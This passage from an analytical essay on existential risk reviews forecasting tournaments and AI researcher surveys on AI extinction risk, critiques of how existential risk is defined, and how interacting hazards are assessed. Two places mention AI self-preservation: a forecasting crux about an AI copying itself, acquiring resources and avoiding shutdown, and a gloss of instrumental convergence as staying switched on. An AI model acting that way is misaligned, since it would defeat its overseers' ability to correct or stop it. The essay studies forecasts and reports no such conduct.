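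More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Bostrom is an odd choice of judge for a comparison between independent groups, since his work founded the field whose estimates are in dispute. Any single judge would have drawbacks, but a panel with different views would have been better.

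### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute held a more concentrated discussion, on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% over the project, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

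The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The participants had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things over the longer term.
- They had broader differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

The study found evidence against the first two and in favour of the last two. This weakens the complaint that the tournament failed only because its format was poor. People who had more opportunity to argue about the central issue still didn't agree, although a two-month project can't rule out that a better format would work.

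Participants also searched for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap. If that is right, even very good capability tests would leave these two groups far apart for years.

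The same people gave much closer estimates when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted major population decline or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the sceptics did think AI could be harmful, but they doubted that it would destroy humanity within the lifetime of a child born today.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so how far apart their views were doesn't show how much experts usually disagree. The study is useful for its findings about why these people disagreed.

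### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments, but each person gives the questions much less thought. The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that asks researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals about the future. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and its 2023 survey had 2,778, about 15% of the people the group contacted.

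Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI able to outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The usually quoted median of 5% for human extinction comes from a question that asks about extinction only indirectly. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's prediction-market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the wording.

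The 5% is therefore conditional on the technology being built, has no deadline, and may include disasters that leave people alive. All three could make it higher than a forecast of extinction by 2100, so comparing it with the tournament's 3% or 0.38% is risky. The format may also matter, because someone who thinks the worst outcome is possible but unlikely has to enter a small number in the last box, and 5 is a natural choice.

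AI Impacts also asked one subset of respondents more directly how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. It asked a different subset how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%.

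The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability cannot be higher. Respondents still gave it a higher figure, probably because a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so accurate reports of the same survey can quote figures from 5% to 19%.

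Wording has an even larger effect on when respondents expect such AI. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two milestones aren't identical, but it is hard to see why they would be 69 years apart. Ord's figure for AI depends partly on expert views about when such AI will arrive.

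Most of the people contacted never answered. If 38% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondents would have given such an estimate, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but a large sample does not correct a bias in who replies. Defending the survey therefore requires showing that its respondents resemble the people who did not reply.

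### What AI researchers know about the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about beliefs instead of probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He describes two clusters of opinion: that AI is a controllable tool, and that it is a potentially uncontrollable agent.

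Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve attention and still be exaggerated in public. But a campaigner could cite the first figure to claim that experts are worried, and a sceptic could cite the second to claim that nearly half of them are not.

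Field argues that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. He says in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. His results suggest that this is a mistake and that considerably more had heard of it. The 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

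The link between knowledge and concern is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment counts against his explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how their views changed, though a short reading may be too little to have an effect.

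The safety researchers in the survey came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. Each of their nine average scores is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. They strongly disagreed that risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, but such a small group, mostly from one programme, can't represent safety researchers in general.

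Field took his nine statements from objections to AI safety raised in 42 earlier interviews, and grouped them using a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Field tried to word the statements neutrally and included some that favour concern, but someone as convinced of the danger as Yampolskiy is likely to have designed a scheme in which scepticism needs explaining. A sceptic designing the survey might have asked concerned respondents how well they knew the history of failed predictions about AI.

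### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). From May to June 2026, it asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

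In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put a nearly identical risk at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. AI became far more capable over the next four years, yet the newer panel gave a lower figure even for its more dangerous scenario. Some experts may have become more confident about safety, but it is more likely that the institute recruited a different mix of people. If so, the choice of experts affected the estimate more than four years of progress did.

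Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates of AI risk than experts do. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, while the public gave it 35%. Expecting AI to cause serious accidents evidently doesn't imply expecting it to kill a tenth of humanity.

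The probability of the rapid scenario is uncertain. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave it a 23% chance, but a reader objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported what respondents were asked. In another round, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026. The institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent results suggest this was a substantial underestimate. If the panel is also underestimating AI progress in general, the figure for the rapid scenario is the more relevant of the two.

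### What the groups have in common

AI Impacts and Field both recruited largely from people who had published conference papers, so their surveys partly sample the same population. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament, the adversarial collaboration and LEAP. It also acknowledges support for a later study of AI risk from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest known donor. The superforecasters' low estimates show that such projects can produce results that donors worried about AI might not welcome. Still, these links make the five projects weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

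The tournament and the surveys also all asked for probabilities as percentages, and a test on the public suggests that this could greatly affect the answers. According to a reader of the full report, answers were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. Another reader thought that examples of very unlikely events shown with the question might explain more of the drop than the odds themselves.

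An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, replied that the effect was probably weaker for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. That seems right, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. It would be easy to test the same switch from percentages to odds on experts, and the results would show how much of the 3% for AI depends on the format.

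Other researchers already build on the tournament's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats them as the "gold standard" for future risks of biological catastrophe, while noting that they may be wrong. A reader who finds similar figures in the tournament and in work based on it could easily mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence.

A commenter on the tournament proposed a way to separate the effect of expertise from that of self-selection. The organisers could recruit academics from unrelated fields, such as history and chemistry, and ask them to spend as many months debating extinction as the experts did. If those who agreed also gave high estimates, the experts' 6% would be due less to their knowledge than to the kind of person who signs up.

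## Do the field's definitions rest on a minority's values?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about how likely extinction is, but they were all forecasting the same event, a world population below 5,000. The best-known definitions of existential risk instead refer to the loss of humanity's potential, and people with different values disagree about what that potential is. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that these definitions depend on values that very few people hold, and that researchers who use them can adopt those values without realising it. Their argument is strong where the definitions cover futures in which humanity survives, but much weaker against estimates of extinction.

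### Three beliefs and a definition

Cremer and Kemp's "techno-utopian approach" combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists hope that digital minds or other successors to today's humans might live far longer and happier lives. Total utilitarians value well-being equally no matter who enjoys it or when, so an extra happy person in a million years counts for as much as one today. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some decisions, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the very distant future.

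In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated how many future lives are at stake. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 more lives of about a century each. If future minds run mainly on computers spread across the reachable universe, his lower bound is the equivalent of 10^52 ordinary lives. Both estimates rely on the utilitarian step of adding up lives, and the second also relies on the transhumanist step of counting digital ones. Bostrom presents his assumptions as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't claim to have settled which theory is right.

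The paper sorts existential risks into four classes, one of which is extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which means control over nature and economic productivity close to the feasible maximum. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches technological maturity but can never put its abilities to good use. In "subsequent ruination", it makes a good start but later loses everything. Bostrom calls these last three classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

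Cremer and Kemp ask readers to imagine people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Many people would call that a triumph, but in Bostrom's scheme it is permanent stagnation, which belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

This odd result follows from Bostrom's own numbers. The stable world would contain about 10^16 lives, or one part in 10^36 of the larger total. A billion good years on Earth is therefore almost as bad as extinction next week if the count includes all those possible lives, but it loses nothing if the count includes only the lives that biological humans could live on Earth.

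The test of technological maturity comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, though Cremer and Kemp attribute it to the original definition. His 2002 paper instead described a "crunch", in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity". One of his examples was a world government, run by a religious or ecological movement, that permanently stops progress. The objection therefore applies to both papers, and the 2002 wording is more openly transhumanist.

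The case is less clear if the people in the stable world could resume technological progress but choose not to. Bostrom's general definition requires the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and a choice that people could reverse at any time doesn't destroy that potential. His definition of stagnation requires only that humanity never reaches maturity. The two definitions conflict in this case, which is a problem for anyone who uses them, whatever their values.

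### Ord's more neutral wording

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means all the futures open to it. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on which of those futures would be best. Since the definition does not mention technological maturity, someone who cares most about equality or virtue could in principle use it too.

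Cremer and Kemp object that this gets the order wrong, because people need some idea of which futures are valuable before they can say which losses are catastrophes. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, which assumes that the futures this would rule out are much better. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect, because readers can see its values and reject them.

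Greaves reaches a similar difficulty through a different argument. If "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact, because the best future could still happen. To count the dictatorship as a catastrophe, we have to consider how likely each future is. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, which nobody can work out without deciding what is valuable.

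The objection is weaker for the most extreme disasters. As Cremer and Kemp accept, almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, so people can agree to prevent one without agreeing on what to do with the time they gain. The objection is stronger when a policy protects one kind of future at the expense of another. A transhumanist sees a long halt to technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone who fears advanced AI may see it as protection.

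Cremer and Kemp note that Ord considers AI the largest risk but recommends research to make it safe instead of stopping or delaying it. They suspect this reflects either the values of the techno-utopian approach or a belief that nobody can stop the technology. The difference matters because the second is a factual belief, which evidence could change.

### Separating causes from ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. Extinction ethics would ask whether human extinction is bad, and why. Existential ethics would ask what kinds of society are good, now and in the distant future. The other two subjects, catastrophic risks and extinction risks, would cover what contributes to each kind of disaster and how likely it is. A volcanologist could then estimate the chance that an eruption kills everyone without taking a view on digital minds, and a Catholic and a utilitarian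 could both use the estimate.

The proposal also limits their criticism. If researchers can estimate the probability of extinction without being longtermists, an estimate isn't wrong merely because longtermists produced it. Critics would have to show that the researchers' values had affected the inputs.

Bostrom had already made part of this distinction. He writes that purely descriptive criteria define extinction and stagnation, and that only the other two classes require a value judgement. This is true of applying the criteria, but choosing them also requires a value judgement. An engineer might be able to tell whether a society had reached technological maturity without making a moral judgement, but deciding that failure to reach it is comparable to extinction requires one.

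Greaves thinks that a definition based on extinction alone is too narrow. It would leave out a permanent totalitarian regime and climate change that permanently reduced the number of people the Earth could support. To address this, Cremer and Kemp would begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Greaves also doubts that descriptive definitions would help people who disagree about values. They might agree on which events count but disagree about how bad those events are, instead of agreeing on how bad the events are but disagreeing about which ones count, and she sees no clear advantage in either.

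Describing events in less value-laden terms helps assessors, because a probability is of little use to other people unless they know which event it refers to, and they can decide for themselves how bad that event would be. Greaves suggests studying particular events this way, such as a regime using AI to lock itself in. In practice, this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want.

Even the definition of plain extinction depends partly on values. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the replacement of people by digital descendants might not count as extinction. It would count for Cremer and Kemp, who want to study *Homo sapiens*. Forecasters can avoid confusion by stating whose survival they mean.

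### How rare are these values?

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share the three beliefs is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and infer that fewer are utilitarians and fewer still total utilitarians. The inference is sound, but the survey does not show that consequentialism is a fringe view. Only 25.9% chose deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rules, and 18.2% chose virtue ethics, so a field based on deontology would have been almost as unrepresentative of philosophers.

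Cremer and Kemp's evidence on transhumanism is a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of the 760 respondents, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered people who had joined an association, so it doesn't measure how many others would accept a longer life or a better memory if offered. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would agree with some or all of transhumanism.

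Their claim that the combination is rare is better supported, because the share of people who hold all three beliefs cannot be larger than the share who hold the least popular one. But someone can care a great deal about extinction without holding all three. A person might hope that 8 billion ordinary humans will live on Earth at any one time for the next 100,000 years, and give each future generation 1% of the weight of the present one. At 80 years a lifetime, that future contains 1,250 generations, so even after the discount, losing it would matter 12.5 times as much as the deaths of everyone now alive. This person would support much of the same work against extinction as Bostrom, but would have no reason to regard the stable, low-technology world as a catastrophe.

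Experiments give a better idea of what the public thinks. Many build on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would destroy the whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

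Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar comparison on British and American participants in 2019. People wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most of humanity but let the rest recover. They seemed to think mainly about the immediate deaths. More people sided with Parfit when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when extinction meant losing a utopian future.

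Cremer and Kemp say that the overlap between public and expert views in this study depends heavily on how the researchers framed the questions. That is fair, but the effect of framing is a problem for both sides. The field's emphasis on lost future generations does seem to be a minority view among unprompted people. Yet many people move towards it once they think about the future, so it is probably less alien to them than the full techno-utopian approach. The utopian version is the least informative, because the researchers told participants how good the future would be, which is one of the things in dispute.

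In later experiments, Caviola and other colleagues found that participants generally thought it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one. This fits total utilitarianism better than the view that creating people is morally neutral. But participants also thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, whereas a total utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally would consider an even split neutral. Cremer and Kemp conclude from this research that support for adding future people depends on the context, and they want surveys and organised public discussions that cover more of the world.

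### Other reasons to prevent extinction

Human extinction would be wrong under many moral views, several of which Bostrom lists in his 2013 paper. The philosopher Robert Adams thought people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and a more just society. Extinction would also frustrate the strong preferences of nearly everyone alive. Some people believe they have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and many religions would condemn the destruction of God's creation. Bostrom also argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

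Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values can oppose extinction. They cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Cremer and Kemp complain that such reasons don't support strong longtermism. They are right, but an assessor doesn't need strong longtermism to estimate how likely extinction is.

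People disagree even about whether extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that premature extinction may not seem bad to people who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or to those who believe that humans do other animals more harm than good. Both groups could still accept an estimate of how likely extinction is.

Values have more influence on which disasters researchers study. Someone who shares Finneron-Burns's view would consider a war that killed 99% of humanity nearly as bad as one that killed everyone, and might spend most of a research budget on the more likely of the two. Bostrom's arithmetic favours spending it on extinction, even if extinction is far less likely. In the 2013 paper he warns against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and Cremer and Kemp think such projects would plausibly include work on lesser global catastrophes.

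### Does it matter if one moral community does most of the work?

Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous for a small, unrepresentative group to have special influence over the fate of the species. Some defenders of the field reply that this is ordinary specialisation. Longtermists care unusually strongly about extinction, so they study it, while people with other values run hospitals, aid agencies and human rights groups. Each community may achieve more by its own standards than it would if every field had the same mix of moral views.

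This is a reasonable defence of who chooses to work on extinction, but it is less convincing when the work leads to policies that affect everybody. Cremer and Kemp's example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might make mass destruction so easy that only extreme surveillance and policing could prevent it. A person who values liberty would lose some of it under such a system, whether or not they shared Bostrom's concern for the distant future.

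Defenders answer that democratic governments consult many other groups before making large changes, so dominating a small research field isn't the same as dominating policy. Cremer and Kemp point to a report by the UN Secretary-General that mentioned existential risks, a British prime minister who cited Ord, and a think tank that passed researchers' advice to the British government. These examples show that the field has access to people in power, but not that it determines what they decide. But specialisation is a weaker defence of the definitions, because officials who adopt a definition may not know which moral assumptions it contains.

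### Whose catastrophes count?

Critics in the humanities object to what the field's definitions leave out. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods focus on genocide, which Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies as "local" because some of humanity survives it. They argue that people who commit genocide are trying to decide permanently which ways of being human may exist. If the perpetrators succeeded, they would permanently limit humanity's future, which is close to Bostrom's own test for an existential risk.

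Schuster and Woods also accuse the field of ignoring a large body of research on genocide. Bostrom complained in 2013 that the Scopus database contained 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Papers on dung beetles still outnumbered those on human extinction by 21 to 1, so Bostrom's complaint holds for the phrase he chose, but the genocide count suggests that a search for that phrase missed relevant work.

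Their search of JSTOR, a database mainly for the humanities and social sciences, is less persuasive. It returned 66,809 results for "human extinction", about 50% more than for "genocide". The search probably found texts that contained the two words separately.

Bostrom could reply that his categories describe how many people a disaster affects, not how much those people matter. He does classify genocide as "terminal" for its victims. If "existential risk" included every genocide, assessors would also need another term for the death of everyone. But research on genocide could improve their estimates even if genocide isn't classified as an existential risk. For example, knowing why governments have tried to destroy whole populations before could help assessors estimate the chance that a government would deliberately release a deadly pathogen.

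Research on peoples who have survived collapse could also help assessors judge whether scattered groups could recover from a global one. Schuster and Woods cite Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured ecosystem collapse, economic crashes and drastic relocation under colonialism, and that they already see themselves as living after an apocalypse.

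Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) argue in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* that popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe is really about "securing white futures", and that many of its authors want to rebuild existing power structures after a disaster. One of their examples is a 2008 proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to stock underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Hanson reasoned that a hundred survivors could not support an industrial society and might have to start again by hunting and gathering. Mitchell and Chaudhury write that he "quite literally" proposed the imprisonment and enslavement of people of colour.

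Hanson, in *Bizarre Accusations*, replied that he meant to hire such people, with their consent, and didn't much care about their race. His original passage mentions neither force nor payment, so the accusation of slavery has no basis in the text. A milder criticism still applies, that the plan gives foragers the job of rebuilding industry without considering whether they would want to. Ord makes a similar assumption when he counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. The criticism has little force against estimates of extinction, since extinction would end every community's way of life.

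In *Extinctiopolitics*, Davidson (2022) objects to the field's politics. He compares the image of the whole species dying to what Sigmund Freud called a "screen memory", a memory that stands in for something more painful and hides it. He argues that the image evokes real disasters, above all the climate crisis, but obscures the social conditions that produce them. In his view, it leads readers to think of humanity as a single victim and to think less about contemporary capitalism's part in destroying the environment.

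Bostrom's 2002 paper gives Davidson some support. In it, Bostrom covers runaway global warming in a few lines and hopes that people will have the technology to counteract it before it becomes truly dangerous. But the field now publishes nearly as much on climate change as on AI. Davidson's argument would be easier to judge if someone examined how often the climate publications discuss who causes emissions and who profits from them. He also makes the common mistake of describing Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as a chance of extinction. Even if he is right about the field's politics, it would not follow that its probability estimates are too high or too low.

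Scholars in the humanities and social sciences disagree about apocalyptic thinking. *Apocalypse from Below* counts Mitchell and Chaudhury among critics who think it encourages authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis, but notes that other theorists have recently defended it. Some of the criticism also comes from inside the field. While working at the Cambridge centre, Hobson (2023) questioned, in *Existential security*, the politics of treating existential risk as a security issue.

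### What today's assessors measure

The stable, equitable world offers a simple way to check whether an assessor has adopted the disputed values.

| Assessor | Outcome assessed | Would the stable, low-technology world count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Extinction, or failure to reach technological maturity, among others | Yes |
| Ord | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Possibly, if progress could never resume |
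| AI Impacts | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No |
| United States Congress, in the 2022 Act | Extinction | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in the tournament | A population below 5,000 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in its newer panel | More than 10% of humanity killed | No |

Other recent work is also concerned simply with extinction. *Extinction of the human species* covers only scenarios that bear on extinction. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister told economists that they had neglected risks that "could permanently end humanity". He contrasted these with recessions, floods and wars, from which societies recover. The contrast resembles Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal disasters, but people can accept it without being transhumanists.

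Stagnation played little part in even the earliest estimates. Bostrom thought in 2002 that a crunch was much less likely than a sudden extinction, and in 2013 he wrote that most discussion of existential risk had been exclusively about extinction. Removing stagnation from the definition would therefore probably change few published numbers by much. Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies more to the founding texts and the most famous estimates than to a tournament, a survey or an Act of Congress.

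Some critics consider the change of wording superficial. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement calling for action on the risk of extinction from AI. An article in Salon (2023) argued that many of the statement's notable signatories accepted several related ideologies from a group that includes transhumanism and longtermism. It also argued that people like Bostrom had developed and popularised the fear of extinction by AI. This may explain why the signatories were worried, but it is not evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

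The article's better point is that these people believe advanced AI would create a utopia if it did not destroy humanity, which gives them a reason to build it as well as to fear it. That affects how much risk they should accept. Suppose everyone agrees that building a certain AI system now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting a century would reduce the risk to 1%. On Bostrom's figures, waiting is clearly better, because the loss from a century's delay is tiny compared with the gain from a 9-percentage-point better chance of reaching a future of 10^52 lives. If that future depended on the system, never building it would be far worse than taking the 1% risk. Someone content with a billion good years on Earth could accept the same probabilities and see no reason to take even that risk.

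## What is missed when hazards are assessed one at a time?

Most estimates of extinction risk take one hazard at a time. An assessor works out the risk from asteroids, then from nuclear war, then from AI, and adds up the results. Jehn and colleagues report that the early literature worked this way, and they call Ord's *The Precipice* one of the clearest descriptions of the approach. Cremer and Kemp complain that this approach "equates risk with hazard". They want assessors to study how hazards interact with one another and with weaknesses in society, because people might survive either of two disasters alone but not both at once.

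### Four parts of a risk

Climate and disaster researchers often divide a risk into four parts. The hazard is the harmful event. Exposure is who or what lies in its way, and vulnerability is how easily it can hurt them. Response is how people's reactions raise or lower the risk. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with no exposure, while under a city the death toll depends on how sturdy the buildings are and what the authorities do next. Responses can also make a disaster worse. When food prices jump, some countries restrict exports, which usually pushes prices up further.

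Published estimates include a judgement about how bad the event would be as well as the hazard itself, so Cremer and Kemp's complaint is unfair to them if taken literally. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's guess that one in 10,000 laboratory pandemics would be existential covered exposure, vulnerability and response together. A fairer complaint is that assessors study the hazard carefully but reduce everything else to a single number. A health minister can't tell from that number whether vaccines or food stores would save more people.

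### An eruption that stops a cooling programme

Cremer and Kemp's best example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would release tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. If a volcanic eruption, a solar flare or a nuclear war grounded them for long, the warming the particles had offset would arrive quickly, which researchers call "termination shock".

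An assessor who took each hazard separately could easily miss this. The eruption might be too small to threaten humanity, the cooling programme would look safe while it was running, and climate change would seem to be under control. The four-part division makes the danger easier to see:

- **Hazard:** an eruption that destroys airfields or the industry that supplies them, followed by rapid warming.
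- **Exposure:** the people and crops in the path of the eruption, and then almost everyone, because the warming is global.
- **Vulnerability:** the amount of warming that the particles are hiding, the lack of spare aircraft, and farms that can't adapt in a few years.
- **Response:** how soon governments restart the programme, and whether they share food or hoard it.

The cooling programme is a response to climate change, but it also creates a new risk. Governments could reduce that risk by keeping spare aircraft in several countries, without doing anything about volcanoes. They would be unlikely to think of this if they had only separate estimates for eruptions and climate change.

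The combination might be less dangerous than it sounds, though. Large eruptions also put reflective particles into the stratosphere, so for a year or two the volcano could replace some of the particles the aircraft would have released. Soot from a nuclear war would also cool the planet, and might partly cancel the sudden warming. An assessor has to work out for each pair of disasters whether together they are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

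### How much can a combination matter?

A calculation with invented figures shows what separate estimates can leave out. Suppose that two independent hazards each have a 10% chance of striking this century, and that either one, if it struck alone, would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. Assessed separately, each carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, so the total is about 0.2%.

Now suppose the two together would have a 50% chance of causing extinction. The chance that exactly one strikes is 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the chance that both do is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The total risk is therefore 0.18 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.68%, more than three times the first answer.

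Ord argues in *The Precipice* that a single catastrophe is more likely than two or more at once. Here a single catastrophe is 18 times as likely as a double one, but double catastrophes account for about three quarters of the extinction risk.

But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Two disasters in the same century may be 60 years apart, which would give people time to recover from the first. One hazard can also make another more likely, as when a famine leads to a war.

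| How the two hazards are related | Chance that they coincide | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed separately | Ignored | 0.20% |
| Independent, and two in one century always count as coinciding | 1% | 0.68% |
| Independent, but they coincide only if less than ten years apart | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| If one strikes, the other has a 30% chance of striking that century | 3% | 1.64% |

The last row keeps each hazard's overall chance at 10% and changes only the link between them. How much the separate estimate misses still depends mainly on the assumed 50% chance that the double disaster kills everyone. If that chance were only 5%, the 0.68% would fall to 0.23%, barely different from the separate estimate. The 50% is also the number with the least evidence, since nobody has ever observed two global catastrophes at once.

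### Starting from the weak point

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability and exposure. They describe a hazard as "what kills us" and a vulnerability as "how we die". They argue that the field has concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring apocalypses", in which a fairly ordinary shock brings down an already fragile society.

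Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Some come from a failure to act, as when governments don't invest in food sources that would survive a volcanic winter. Others are by-products of things people do for good reasons, such as relying on the same few staple crops worldwide. They also count weaknesses that people keep on purpose. For example, the United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, although the warning systems can fail, accepting some danger of an accident in return for stronger deterrence.

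People also choose to expose themselves to hazards. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues argue, without criticising the residents who went back, that societies often put culture, history or money ahead of survival, and that an assessor who expects everyone to avoid danger will misjudge exposure.

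An assessor using this approach would begin with a weakness and list the shocks, including small ones, that could exploit it. For the staple crops, the list might include a plant disease, a war between exporters and a severe volcanic eruption. The assessor would also ask why the weakness persists, which is often a question for lawyers and political scientists.

The categories are unclear enough that two assessors could easily sort the same danger differently. Liu and colleagues list AI among both the vulnerabilities and the exposures, and they list supervolcanoes, which most people would call a hazard, among the exposures. The paper gives no units or values for the terms it multiplies, so the formula is more a reminder than a calculation. They also concede that some hazards are so large that the other terms hardly matter. Good institutions would not help, for example, if a physics experiment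 made this part of space uninhabitable.

### Starting from what would fail

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) begins with the systems that keep people alive, from the body's own cells to ecosystems, food supply and electricity. For each scenario, an assessor identifies which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. After an asteroid impact, for example, the food supply fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people lack the means to deflect the asteroid beforehand.

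Avin and colleagues applied the first two steps to eight scenarios, including termination shock. Asteroid impacts, very large eruptions and nuclear wars all turned out to threaten food supplies by blocking sunlight. Specialists in these hazards might never meet, but a single measure, such as producing food without sunlight, could help against all three.

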